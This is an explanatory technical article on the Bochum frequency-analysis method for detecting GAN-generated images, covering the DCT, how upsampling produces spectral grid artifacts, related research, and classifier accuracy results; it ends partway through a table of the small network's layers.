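# The Bochum frequency-analysis method for detecting GAN-generated images

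## GAN images and the frequency spectrum

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are image generators built from two neural networks that compete during training. By 2019 the best of them produced portraits that people often took for photographs. On whichfaceisreal.com, where visitors see one real and one generated face and try to pick the real one, accuracy reportedly peaked at about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) showed in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* that the same images are far easier to separate by their frequency spectrum, a measure of how much of an image consists of gradual changes in brightness and how much of rapid ones.

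The GAN images that Frank and colleagues examined look real but have abnormal frequency spectra, often with a regular grid that photographs lack. They traced the grid to upsampling, the step in which a network enlarges an image. Because the pattern is so regular, simple classifiers can use it to detect GAN images. A linear one distinguished photographs from faces generated by NVIDIA's StyleGAN without an error on the test set.

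The Bochum researchers called the problem structural because every GAN of the time used upsampling, and they argued that their method would therefore remain usable. In the Ruhr-Universität Bochum press release *Recognising fake images using frequency analysis* (2020), Joel Frank made the broader claim that the artifacts were "a structural problem of all deep learning algorithms". The paper's experiments tested only GANs, so his claim was a prediction for other kinds of generator.

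The six authors are Joel Frank, Thorsten Eisenhofer, Lea Schönherr, Asja Fischer, Dorothea Kolossa and Thorsten Holz, from the chairs of systems security, machine learning and digital signal processing at Bochum's Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security. They presented the paper on 15 July 2020 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a leading conference in the field, and put their code and trained models online. The German Research Foundation funded the work through CASA (Cyber Security in the Age of Large-Scale Adversaries), a research cluster at Bochum.

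### Generator and discriminator

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014. The generator $G$ takes a short list of random numbers $z$, the latent code, and turns it into an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is real. In the original version, both networks train on one shared score:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

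Here $x$ is a real training image and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The first term is high when the discriminator rates real images near 1, and the second is high when it rates generated images near 0. Training alternates between adjusting $D$ to raise the score and adjusting $G$ to lower it. The generator affects only the second term, which it can lower only by producing images that the discriminator rates as real.

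StyleGAN, which Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) described in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, turns a latent code of 512 numbers into a colour image of 1024 × 1024 pixels, which contains more than three million numbers. (The Bochum paper gives the length of the code as 100, which makes no difference to its argument.) The generator starts from a grid of 4 × 4 positions and doubles the width and height eight times, with two layers of computation at each size.

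Different stages control different features of the image. When Karras and colleagues copied the settings of the coarsest layers from one generated face to another, the pose, face shape and glasses transferred too. Copying the settings of the finest layers mainly transferred the colour scheme and microstructure. A network built this way can form the rough picture on a small grid, which takes less computation, and add the detail later.

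Some GANs start from a photograph instead of random numbers, for instance to turn a horse into a zebra. Many of these first shrink the photograph to a small grid of features and then enlarge it again, so they contain upsampling too. Frank and colleagues considered removing upsampling, but that would give up the compact latent code. StyleGAN already had 26.2 million parameters, and training only at full resolution seemed infeasible to them for the foreseeable future.

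### Spatial frequency and the discrete cosine transform

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness changes across an image. A clear sky has almost only low frequencies, while hair, fabric and sharp edges also have high ones. The Bochum group measured how much of each frequency an image contains using the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. The DCT rewrites an image as a weighted sum of cosine patterns without losing information.

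For a single row of $N$ pixels $I_0, \dots, I_{N-1}$, the common variant, called type II, is

$$D_k = w(k)\sum_{x=0}^{N-1} I_x \cos\left[\frac{\pi}{N}\left(x+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)k\right], \qquad w(0)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}}, \quad w(k)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}} \text{ for } k>0.$$

The index $k$ is the number of half-waves that fit into the row. At $k=0$ the pattern is flat, at $k=1$ it falls once from left to right, and at $k=N-1$ it changes sign from each pixel to the next. Each coefficient $D_k$ measures how strongly the row resembles the $k$-th pattern.

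Four pixels are enough to see this work:

| Row of pixels | $D_0$ | $D_1$ | $D_2$ | $D_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 12, 10, 12 | 22 | −0.77 | 0 | −1.85 |

The flat row consists only of the flat pattern. In the second row, brightness alternates, and the largest coefficient after $D_0$ is the last one. Multiplying the four pixels by the cosine values for $k=3$ (about 0.383, −0.924, 0.924 and −0.383) and adding the results gives −2.61, which the weight $\sqrt{2/4}$ scales to −1.85. The sign depends only on which pixels are the bright ones. The small value at $D_1$ appears because an alternating row does not exactly match any of the four cosine patterns.

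An image of $N_1 \times N_2$ pixels needs a cosine for each direction:

$$D_{k,\ell} = \sum_{x=0}^{N_1-1} w(k)\cos\left[\frac{\pi}{N_1}\left(x+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)k\right]\left(\sum_{y=0}^{N_2-1} w(\ell)\cos\left[\frac{\pi}{N_2}\left(y+\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\ell\right] I_{x,y}\right)$$

Here $k$ is the number of half-waves across the image and $\ell$ the number down it, and each weight uses the $N$ for its own direction. The inner sum transforms each column of pixels and the outer sum then transforms along the rows, which is the order programs follow. The result is a grid the same size as the image, with the lowest frequencies in the top left corner and the highest in the bottom right. The top right and bottom left corners correspond to patterns that change fast in one direction and hardly at all in the other.

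The Bochum paper gives different weights for this formula, $\sqrt{1/4N}$ and $\sqrt{1/2N}$. The documentation of SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, uses these weights with a sum multiplied by 2. The paper's formula omits that factor, so taken literally it gives two-dimensional coefficients a quarter of the standard size. The difference does not affect classification, because Frank and colleagues first took the logarithm of the coefficients, subtracted the mean and scaled the result to unit variance. A constant factor becomes a constant offset in the logarithm, and subtracting the mean removes it.

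### What a normal spectrum looks like

Photographs of very different things have surprisingly similar spectra. Vision researchers have reported since the 1980s that the average power of natural images at frequency $f$ falls roughly as

$$P(f) \propto \frac{1}{f^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha \approx 2.$$

Power is the square of a coefficient's size. With $\alpha = 2$, doubling the frequency reduces the power to a quarter, and multiplying the frequency by a hundred reduces it to one ten-thousandth. Power falls because neighbouring pixels mostly have similar colours, so low-frequency waves describe most of a picture and only edges and texture need high-frequency ones. The drop is so steep that Frank and colleagues plotted their spectra on a logarithmic scale. They averaged over 10,000 images at a time, which blurs out the content of individual pictures and leaves what the set has in common.

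The average spectrum of real faces faded smoothly from the top left corner to the bottom right. The average for StyleGAN's faces had higher values and a grid-like pattern throughout, with strong components at the highest frequencies.

The power law holds only on average and can be far off at high frequencies. In *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images*, Dzanic, Shah and Witherden (2019) examined the top quarter of the frequency range with the Fourier transform, which is closely related to the DCT. In real faces of 1024 × 1024 pixels, the size of the coefficients at first fell with about the fourth power of the frequency and then levelled off. Under the general law, it would fall with only about the first power. The exponent was below 1 for four of the five generators they tested, and for the fifth, StyleGAN2, the successor of StyleGAN, it fell below 1 only when they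 raised the frequency threshold. The general law is therefore too rough a standard for a detector, which has to compare generated images with real ones of the same kind and size.

### Earlier and concurrent work

Frank and colleagues overstated the gap in earlier work when they wrote in their abstract that an analysis of deep fakes in the frequency domain "has been missing so far". Their own survey lists detectors with hand-crafted frequency features, and several groups had come closer to such an analysis than those detectors did.

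Suspicion of upsampling goes back to *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016). The paper attributed the faint checkerboard patterns in many generated images to deconvolution, a learned upsampling operation that can cover some pixels more often than others. Generators with random weights produced these patterns before any training, which pointed to the architecture as the source.

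In *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?*, Marra, Gragnaniello and colleagues (2018) adapted a technique from camera forensics, where investigators identify a camera by the noise its sensor leaves in every photograph. They used a denoising filter to remove the visible content from 512 images generated by one GAN, then averaged what remained. This produced a stable, nearly periodic pattern that differed for each GAN. By matching images to these patterns, they identified the correct source among 20 GANs and two cameras about 90% of the time.

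The closest precursor is *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, which appeared in 2019, a year before the Bochum paper was presented. In it, Zhang, Karaman and Chang proved that a basic step of upsampling places copies of an image's spectrum at high frequencies, and they showed the resulting regularly spaced bright spots in the spectrum of a GAN-made face. They also trained classifiers on spectra. One trained only on real and fake images of horses averaged 92.9% accuracy over 14 categories of image, compared with 81.2% for the same network trained on pixels. But it did no better than chance on satellite photographs, whose rows of small, regular buildings have an unusual spectrum of their own. This was an early sign that subject matter can confuse this kind of detector.

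Two simpler detectors followed in November 2019. In *Unmasking DeepFakes with simple Features*, Durall, Keuper and colleagues (2019) averaged the spectrum over all directions, reducing each large face image to a curve of 722 numbers, and separated real from generated faces with 100% accuracy. They stressed that 20 labelled images were enough, but a fifth of the images were held out for testing, so that result is based on only four. The run with 4,000 images, which tested on 800, is much better evidence. Dzanic and colleagues reduced the curve further, to two numbers describing its height and slope, and reached 99.2% accuracy on large uncompressed images. Moderate JPEG compression cut this to 83.9%. Averaging over directions gives a compact summary but loses most of the shape of a grid in the spectrum.

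The Bochum paper does not cite these two papers or the one by Zhang and colleagues. It does cite two others, which Frank and colleagues described as concurrent and independent. In *Watch your Up-Convolution*, Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020) also attributed the distorted spectra to upsampling, and proposed correcting them with an extra penalty during training. The Bochum group tried a similar penalty, but it either had no effect or made the training collapse.

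Wang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained a large network on the pixels of images from one generator, ProGAN, and found that it also recognised images from most of ten others. They also plotted average spectra, an idea they credited to Zhang and colleagues. Most generators showed periodic dots or lines, but ProGAN and BigGAN, which they considered the most effective GANs of their type, showed relatively few. This fits poorly with the Bochum finding of "severe artifacts" in every GAN, though the two groups prepared their images differently. Wang and colleagues subtracted a blurred copy of each image before taking a Fourier transform, while the Bochum group applied the DCT directly.

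Papers published before July 2020 had already described the grid in GAN spectra, linked it to upsampling and proposed classifying images by their spectra. The Bochum group studied these ideas more systematically by comparing several GANs trained on the same photographs, retraining StyleGAN with different upsampling methods to test whether upsampling caused the grid, and measuring how much the full two-dimensional spectrum improved a range of classifiers, from linear models to neural networks.

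## How upsampling leaves a pattern in the spectrum

### The average spectra of five generators

The argument that upsampling leaves a pattern began with the average spectrum of StyleGAN's faces, which showed a grid and an excess of high frequencies. Frank and colleagues found the grid especially clear in the top right and bottom left corners. The grid was the most visible difference, but subtracting the average spectrum of real faces also revealed irregularities off the grid.

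The pattern might have come from a fault in that particular StyleGAN. To test this, the Bochum group took four GANs from the top ten entries in a 2019 contest on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions, in which entrants trained networks to generate pictures of dogs. The four (BigGAN, ProGAN, another StyleGAN and SN-DCGAN) were all trained on the same Stanford collection of dog photographs, and the group averaged the spectra of 10,000 images from each. All four spectra fell steeply towards high frequencies, as they do in photographs. Grids were common but varied between GANs. StyleGAN's spectrum was closest to that of the real dog photographs, but its values were too high along the top and left edges. The separate colour channels showed the same patterns as the greyscale images.

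The four networks enlarge images in different ways. SN-DCGAN uses transposed convolution (also called deconvolution), which puts zeros between the values and then applies a learned filter. The other three enlarge by a fixed rule, such as copying the nearest value, and then apply a learned layer. Designers had switched to fixed rules because they removed the visible checkerboards. Since the grid still appeared in the spectrum, Frank and colleagues suspected that both kinds of enlargement leave a trace.

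### Why doubling a row copies its spectrum

The Bochum paper contains no derivation, but Zhang and colleagues and Durall and colleagues both give one. It is shortest with the Fourier transform. For a row of pixels $x_0, x_1, \dots$ the transform is

$$X(\omega) = \sum_n x_n e^{-i\omega n}.$$

The frequency $\omega$ runs from 0, for a flat row, to $\pi$, for a row that alternates from each pixel to the next. Now double the row by putting a zero after every pixel, so that $y_{2n} = x_n$ and $y_{2n+1} = 0$. Only the even positions contribute to the sum:

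$$Y(\omega) = \sum_n x_n e^{-i\omega \cdot 2n} = X(2\omega).$$

Every wave now stretches over twice as many pixels, so it moves to half its old frequency, and the old spectrum fits into the lower half of the range. The upper half is not empty, however. $X$ repeats every $2\pi$, and for real-valued pixels it has the same size at $\omega$ and $-\omega$. Therefore

$$|Y(\pi - \omega)| = |X(2\pi - 2\omega)| = |X(2\omega)| = |Y(\omega)|,$$

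which means that the upper half is a mirror image of the lower half. A flat row shows why. The pixels 10, 10 become 10, 0, 10, 0, which is a flat row of 5 plus an alternating row of +5 and −5. The alternating part is the copy, and it is as strong as the original.

Practical methods fill the gaps with something better than zeros. Copying the nearest pixel gives the same result as inserting zeros and then applying the filter [1, 1], which multiplies the spectrum by $2\cos(\omega/2)$. That factor shrinks to zero as $\omega$ approaches $\pi$, so it weakens the copy more than the original. The original StyleGAN then smooths the result with the filter [1, 2, 1], which contributes two more cosine factors. A wider filter, [1, 4, 6, 4, 1], contributes four. Content at $\omega$ has its copy at $\pi - \omega$, so the strength of the copy relative to the original is

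$$\tan^m(\omega/2),$$

where $m$ is the number of cosine factors: 0 for zero insertion, 1 for nearest neighbour, and 3 or 5 with the smoothing filters added.

When a generator doubles a row of 128 pixels to 256, DCT coefficient $k$ of the larger row corresponds to $\omega = \pi k/256$. Content at $\pi/2$ in the small row moves to $\pi/4$, which is coefficient 64, and its copy lands at coefficient 192. The last column below shows the same calculation for very fine detail in the small row, which lands at coefficient 120 with its copy at 136.

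| Way of filling the gaps | Copy at 192 relative to original at 64 | Copy at 136 relative to original at 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1 | 1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Nearest neighbour, then [1, 2, 1] | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbour, then [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] | 0.012 | 0.61 |

These figures are illustrative, not measurements from any of the papers, and they leave out the learned layers that follow each enlargement. They still show why smoothing is an imperfect remedy. It suppresses the copies of coarse content almost completely, but near the middle of the range the original and the copy lie close together, and a short filter weakens both by nearly the same amount. A stronger filter also removes real detail. The widest one in the table cuts the original at coefficient 120 to about 22% of its strength, relative to a flat area. Zhang and colleagues noted that a generator that smooths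 too much produces images that are blurry and therefore easy to recognise.

A generator doubles its grid several times, and each doubling copies the spectrum, including any copies made by earlier doublings. With plain zero insertion, two doublings put a copy of the flat component halfway up the frequency range, at coefficient 128 of a 256-pixel row. Three doublings put copies at 64, 128 and 192. The bright spots that Zhang and colleagues found in a GAN-made face correspond to two doublings, since they lay at a quarter and three quarters of the width of a spectrum centred on frequency zero. In an image, the copying happens along both rows and columns, so the copies form a grid.

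Smoothing also acts separately in each direction. In the example above, StyleGAN's filter reduces a copy displaced only sideways to 0.07 of its strength, and a copy displaced both sideways and downwards to 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.005. This may be why the grid in StyleGAN's faces was so noticeable in the top right and bottom left corners.

*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025) extends the derivation to whole networks that generate sound. The outputs of hidden layers usually have a large constant component, because the layers add fixed offsets and often set negative values to zero. Deconvolution copies this component to regularly spaced positions in the spectrum, where it forms sharp peaks, and later layers copy the peaks again. Each learned filter has only a few values, so its effect varies slowly along the spectrum and is unlikely to cancel every narrow peak. The positions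 of the peaks therefore depend on the architecture, not on the training data or learned weights. Peaks appeared at the predicted positions in the output of open-source music models, and a simple detector that looks for them exceeded 99% accuracy in several tests, including some on the commercial generators Suno and Udio.

The paper also applies its result to linear interpolation, where the argument is weaker. The interpolating filter is zero at the frequencies where upsampling places copies of the constant component, so it removes those peaks, although later layers may reintroduce them. The mathematics alone is therefore not enough to predict how much of a grid should remain for a GAN that interpolates, such as StyleGAN.

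### Three StyleGANs with different upsampling

The Bochum group therefore tested the cause directly by training three StyleGANs that differed only in their upsampling. All three used the standard settings and were trained on 256 × 256 pixel photographs of bedrooms from the LSUN collection. The first copied the nearest pixel. The second kept StyleGAN's usual method, which copies pixels and then applies the [1, 2, 1] filter, and which the paper calls bilinear. The third, called binomial, used the filter [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] instead. The average spectra became smoother as the filter grew. The group then trained a linear classifier to tell each network's images from real photographs, once on pixels and once on DCT coefficients.

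| Upsampling | Accuracy on pixels | Accuracy on DCT coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 74.77% | 98.24% |
| Bilinear | 62.13% | 85.96% |
| Binomial | 52.64% | 84.20% |

Guessing would give 50%, so heavier smoothing removed nearly everything a linear classifier could use in the pixels, but much less of what it could use in the spectrum. The group attributed the lack of a perfect score to the lower resolution, which requires fewer upsampling steps than the 1024-pixel faces. A small neural network trained on the DCT coefficients still reached 100% on all three sets.

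The small drop in accuracy from bilinear to binomial surprised Frank and colleagues, because the binomial spectrum looked much cleaner. It is also odd given the derivation. In the example at coefficient 192, the copy weakens by a factor of about six at each step, from nearest neighbour to bilinear and from bilinear to binomial, but accuracy fell by 12 points at the first step and by less than 2 at the second. One possible reason is that copies near the middle of the range remain after all of these filters. Another is that the classifier received rescaled logarithms of the coefficients, so a faint but regular deviation could matter as much as a strong one.

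To see which frequencies mattered, the researchers trained another linear classifier with a penalty that pushes unimportant weights to zero, and plotted the remaining weights by frequency. For the binomial images, the weights still formed a grid. This is the best evidence in the paper that the classifiers relied on upsampling artifacts and not on another difference between the sets. However, the binomial spectrum also had scattered artifacts outside the grid. For the large StyleGAN faces, most of the weight was on high frequencies generally and on the top right and bottom left corners.

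The experiment shows that the choice of upsampling method affects the artifacts. It cannot show that upsampling causes all of them, because every network tested used upsampling. The paper also reports only one network per method, with no repeated training runs to measure how much the scores vary by chance.

Zhang and colleagues had taken a different approach with AutoGAN, a network built like the generator of CycleGAN, which can turn horses into zebras. They trained AutoGAN only to reproduce the photographs it received. If the architecture leaves the pattern, these reproductions should carry it too, and a detector trained on them should recognise CycleGAN's fakes without having seen any. A spectrum classifier trained on horse photographs and their reproductions averaged 94.0% over 14 categories of CycleGAN images, slightly better than the 92.9% from training on CycleGAN's own fakes. When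 the training photographs were winter landscapes, however, the average was 72.4%, against 92.1% with CycleGAN's fakes. The architecture clearly leaves a usable trace, but the test does not separate the effect of upsampling from that of the rest of the network.

Newer experiments also link upsampling to frequency patterns in other kinds of network. *Fourier-Guided Attention Upsampling for Image Super-Resolution* (2025) compares three upsampling methods in an otherwise identical network for enlarging photographs and finds repeated frequency patterns in the results. *dCoNNear* (2025) tests three methods in networks that process sound. With a pure 1 kHz tone as input, all three produced extra peaks, which training did not remove.

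### Changing only the last step

Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung challenged the "structural problem" a year later in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection* (2021), which set out to show that generated images need not have abnormal high frequencies. They reasoned that a small grid cannot hold the highest frequencies of the final image, so any excess at those frequencies must come mainly from the last enlargement.

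One experiment used three GANs with the same architecture but different training objectives (DCGAN, LSGAN and WGAN-GP), trained on faces at 128 × 128 pixels. All three originally used transposed convolution throughout. The researchers varied only the last upsampling step, replacing it with zero insertion, nearest neighbour or bilinear interpolation, followed by learned filters of various sizes and numbers. Including the unmodified networks, there were 39 training runs. Every network that inserted zeros at the last step produced too much high-frequency content. Of the 24 that interpolated, 22 closely matched the real faces in high-frequency content, and image quality stayed about the same. Larger or additional learned filters did not fix the excess from zero insertion. A GAN's training objective does not explicitly penalise an incorrect spectrum, so training did little to make the filters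 correct it.

The two-number detector of Dzanic and colleagues also failed on images from the modified networks. Trained on images from the unmodified GANs, it detected fewer than 0.5% of the faces from networks that interpolated, but between 68% and almost 100% of those from networks that inserted zeros. Its training data included no images from the interpolating networks, so the result shows how badly it transfers across a small change of architecture. The result doesn't show how well a detector trained on the new images would do.

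None of this directly contradicts the Bochum experiment. Chandrasegaran and colleagues averaged each spectrum over all directions, which largely hides a grid, and compared the resulting curves by eye. They also left the earlier transposed convolutions in place, which create copies lower in the spectrum. The grid could therefore have survived in images whose averaged curve looked normal. The result does, however, refute the stronger belief that a convolutional generator cannot reproduce the high frequencies of photographs.

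Interpolating at the last step does not always remove the excess at high frequencies either, and Chandrasegaran and colleagues did not claim that it does. In StarGAN, which edits photographs of faces, bilinear interpolation removed the excess but nearest-neighbour interpolation did not. StyleGAN2 uses bilinear interpolation and still has a peak at the highest frequencies.

### The discriminator and the training signal

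Upsampling does not easily explain that peak. Durall and colleagues trained a small network to shrink photographs and then enlarge them again in a single step. Enlarging with transposed convolution added high frequencies, as the derivation predicts, but enlarging with interpolation left too few. If interpolation removes high frequencies, something else in StyleGAN2 must be adding them back.

Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021), in *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, looked for the cause by testing the generator and the discriminator separately. They first trained a generator without a discriminator to reproduce ten given images, using a pixel-by-pixel loss. Generators that upsampled by zero insertion left a peak at the highest frequency. The peak disappeared when the researchers added a second loss on the logarithm of the averaged spectrum. The learned layers can therefore compensate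 for the artifacts if training penalises them enough. A pixel loss alone penalises them too little, because the artifacts are faint and contribute little to the total error.

In the second test, the researchers adjusted the pixels of ten images directly, guided only by a discriminator, with no generator. To find out whether high frequencies were the difficulty, they also used artificial images with equally strong components at one low and one high frequency. The discriminator corrected both at about the same pace, but it did badly at frequencies where the target had little content. High frequencies are weak in photographs, which makes it look as though the discriminator cannot detect them. The discriminator also shrinks an image while analysing it, and this downsampling added further errors to the pictures.

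Schwarz and colleagues concluded that upsampling alone cannot explain the abnormal spectra. This qualifies the Bochum account more than it overturns it. Upsampling introduces the copies, and they persist because the discriminator provides too weak a training signal for the generator to remove them. Their experiments used spectra averaged over directions, so the results concern the excess at high frequencies more than the grid.

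If the training signal causes the pattern, a better signal should help, and several groups have tried to provide one. Besides the penalty that had failed, Frank and colleagues tried a second discriminator that received the DCT. Like the penalty, it had no effect at a low weight and made training collapse at a high one.

Durall and colleagues reported success with their own spectral penalty, but only after enlarging the network. In their small test network, a single 3 × 3 filter could not correct the spectrum however heavily they weighted the penalty, while three layers of 5 × 5 filters could. Chandrasegaran and colleagues later found that the published code also used nearest-neighbour upsampling at the last step. In their runs, this upsampling and the three filter layers were enough to correct the spectrum without the penalty. They added that the penalty, as programmed, only scaled the generator's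 loss and did not guide the generator towards a correct spectrum. The reported success is therefore weak evidence that such a penalty works.

Schwarz and colleagues fine-tuned StyleGAN2 with an extra discriminator that received only the averaged spectrum. They measured success by how often a simple spectral classifier could still identify the images, where 50% is chance. They measured image quality by FID, a standard distance between sets of real and generated images, where lower is better.

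| Images | Classifier accuracy before | Accuracy after | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, 256 × 256 | 92% | 80% | 6.5 | 8.4 |
| Dogs, 512 × 512 | 92% | 66% | 7.4 | 12.1 |
| Faces, 1024 × 1024 | 99% | 94% | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The extra discriminator improved the spectrum most for the dog images, which also lost the most quality. It barely helped with large faces, the case the Bochum paper began with.

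### Other sources of artifacts

Later designs suggest that the nonlinear functions a network applies between its filters are also a cause, one that neither side of the 2021 dispute had tested. One such function sets all negative values to zero. Applied to a smooth wave, it creates sharp corners, which add high frequencies. Frequencies too high for the pixel grid reappear as false lower ones, an effect called aliasing. According to *Alias-Free Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), the work on StyleGAN3 identified upsampling, downsampling and nonlinear functions as sources of aliasing. StyleGAN3 uses better smoothing filters for upsampling and temporarily doubles the grid around each nonlinear function so that the new frequencies can be filtered out. *Aliasing-Free Neural Audio Synthesis* (2025) likewise modifies both the upsampling and the nonlinear functions in networks that generate sound.

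Researchers still usually attribute regular peaks in the spectra of images from newer generators to upsampling, but Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Spectral Peaks* that the training data may also contribute. This is compatible with the result for music generators, since the architecture could determine where peaks can occur while the data influence their strength. *Spectral and Trajectory Regularization for Diffusion Transformer Super-Resolution* (2026) reports that patch size can set the period of the pattern in networks that process an image as separate patches. According to *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), a mechanism common to all generators is still insufficiently characterised.

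## The classifiers and their test results

A classifier can use the artifacts even if their cause is unsettled, as long as they appear reliably in generated images. Frank and colleagues prepared images for all their frequency classifiers by computing the DCT, taking the logarithm of the coefficients and standardising the result. They then trained classifiers ranging from a linear model to a network with about nine million parameters.

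### Preparing the spectrum

The DCT concentrates a repeating pattern in a few coefficients. A faint checkerboard changes every pixel slightly, and the picture's content easily hides it. In the spectrum, it occupies the same few coefficients in every image of the same size.

The DCT alone does almost nothing to help a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Each DCT coefficient is already a weighted sum of pixels, so a linear classifier on pixels can compute any score that one on coefficients can.

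Taking the logarithm of each coefficient's size, ignoring the sign, can make generated images easier to separate from photographs. Suppose one coefficient is +3 or −3 in photographs and +6 or −6 in generated images, with both signs equally common. A threshold of 4.5 on the raw coefficient catches the generated images with +6 but misses those with −6. The logarithm is 1.10 for every photograph and 1.79 for every generated image, so a single threshold separates them all. The logarithm also narrows the large gap between the values at low and high frequencies.

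Ricker, Damm and colleagues (2022) tested these steps separately in *Towards the Detection of Diffusion Model Deepfakes*, a study of newer generators. They trained linear classifiers on small greyscale crops of bedroom images from five GANs. Using plain DCT coefficients instead of pixels raised accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. Taking the logarithm of the coefficients raised accuracy on ProGAN from 64.8% on pixels to 74.9% and made two other GANs easier to detect, but it lowered accuracy on StyleGAN from 91.1% to 86.4%. This is likely because the logarithm discards each coefficient's sign. If a generator leaves a pattern with the same sign in every image, a linear classifier can already find it in the pixels.

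The last step of preparation is to standardise each coefficient:

$$z_{k,\ell} = \frac{\log|D_{k,\ell}| - \mu_{k,\ell}}{\sigma_{k,\ell}}$$

Here $\mu_{k,\ell}$ and $\sigma_{k,\ell}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the coefficient's logarithm over many images. Training penalises large weights, and a coefficient that varies little would need a large weight to influence the result. Standardising avoids this by putting all frequencies on the same scale.

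The linear classifier then estimates the probability that an image is generated:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}, \qquad s = b + \sum_{k,\ell} w_{k,\ell}\, z_{k,\ell}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_{k,\ell}$ and the offset $b$ to make $p$ high for generated images and low for photographs. Frank and colleagues called this ridge regression, although with their loss it is more often called regularised logistic regression. They tried four penalty strengths, from 0.0001 to 0.1, and kept the one that worked best on a separate validation set.

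### Telling StyleGAN faces from photographs

For the basic test, the group took 16,000 photographs from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), the dataset used to train StyleGAN, and generated 16,000 faces with StyleGAN. They used 20,000 images for training, 2,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing, with equal numbers of real and generated faces in each set. The linear classifier scored 75.78% on pixels and 100% on DCT coefficients.

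The linear classifier made no errors on the 10,000 test images, so its true error rate for such images is very probably below 0.03%. A perfect score on the training images would have been weak evidence of accuracy. Even a greyscale image of this size has more than a million coefficients, and a linear classifier with that many weights can separate almost any 20,000 images.

Because StyleGAN was trained on FFHQ, its images closely matched the real ones in subject and framing, so the classifier probably did not rely on differences in content. But the conditions were ideal, because the images were unaltered, at full resolution, and from a generator that the classifier had trained on. In the experiment with three StyleGANs, which used images of 256 × 256 pixels, the same kind of classifier scored below 100%.

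### Identifying the generator

Source identification is harder because the classifier has to decide which generator, if any, made an image. The Bochum group took their test from *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (2018), in which Yu, Davis and Fritz trained four GANs (ProGAN, SN-DCGAN, CramerGAN and MMDGAN) on two collections, LSUN bedrooms and CelebA celebrity portraits. Real photographs are the fifth source, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy.

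For each collection, Frank and colleagues generated 150,000 images of 128 × 128 pixels with each of these GANs and added 150,000 photographs. They used 500,000 images for training, 100,000 for validation and 150,000 for testing, and compared five methods:

- **Nearest neighbours** finds the training images most similar to a new image and picks their most common source.
- **Eigenfaces** reduces each image to the main ways in which the training images vary, then applies a linear classifier.
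- **PRNU** (short for photo-response non-uniformity) is the fingerprint method of Marra and colleagues.
- **The Yu network** is a convolutional network with about 9 million parameters.
- **The small Bochum network** is also convolutional, but has only about 170,000 parameters.

The first three classifiers used a subset of 100,000 training and 25,000 test images, mainly because nearest neighbours and Eigenfaces are hard to run on very large sets.

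| Method | LSUN, pixels | LSUN, DCT | CelebA, pixels | CelebA, DCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 39.96% | 81.56% | 29.22% | 71.58% |
| Eigenfaces | 47.07% | 94.31% | 57.58% | 88.39% |
| PRNU | 64.28% | – | 80.09% | – |
| Yu network | 98.33% | 99.61% | 99.70% | 99.91% |
| Small Bochum network | 98.95% | 99.64% | 97.80% | 99.07% |

Every method that used the DCT became more accurate, and the simplest methods improved the most. On bedroom images, the accuracy of Eigenfaces, a technique from the 1980s, doubled to 94.31%.

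The networks had little room to improve, so Frank and colleagues also compared error rates. For the small network, the error fell from 1.05% to 0.36% on LSUN, a reduction of 66%. On CelebA it fell from 2.20% to 0.93%, a reduction of 58%, though they reported 50%. For the Yu network they reported reductions of 75% and 66%, but the accuracies in the table give 77% and 70%.

On LSUN, the small network with DCT input was more accurate than the Yu network with pixel input. This supports the abstract's claim that the method surpasses the state of the art and the introduction's claim that it does so with far simpler models. The second claim does not hold on CelebA, where the small network misclassified 0.93% of the images, compared with 0.30% for the Yu network with pixel input. The most accurate classifier on CelebA was the Yu network with DCT input, which is not a small model.

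Frank and colleagues took PRNU's low scores as evidence that a detector should use the entire spectrum, since PRNU filters out the low frequencies. An experiment by Yu and colleagues makes this explanation doubtful. They gave their network only one band of frequencies, the detail lost when a 32 × 32 version of an image is shrunk to 16 × 16. The network still identified the source of 98.52% of CelebA images in a test with ten ProGANs and real photographs. PRNU may have done worse because it compares images with a fixed fingerprint, whereas a network learns which features to use. PRNU's score also depends on the implementation. Yu and colleagues had measured 86.61% on CelebA, while Frank and colleagues measured 80.09%.

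### The small network

The small network has four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across their input, and a final layer that scores each of the five sources. The parameter counts below are calculated from the layer sizes in the paper and include one offset per filter or output.

| Layer | Output size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 convolution | 128 × 128 × 3 | 84 |
| 3 × 3 convolution | 128 × 128 × 8 | 224 |
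| 2 × 2 averaging | 64 × 64 × 8 | 0 |
| 3 × 3 convolution | 64 × 64 × 16 | 1,168 |
| 2 × 2 averaging | 32 × 32 × 16 | 0 |
| 3 × 3 convolution | 32 × 32 × 32 | 4,640 |
| Final layer | 5 | 163,845 |

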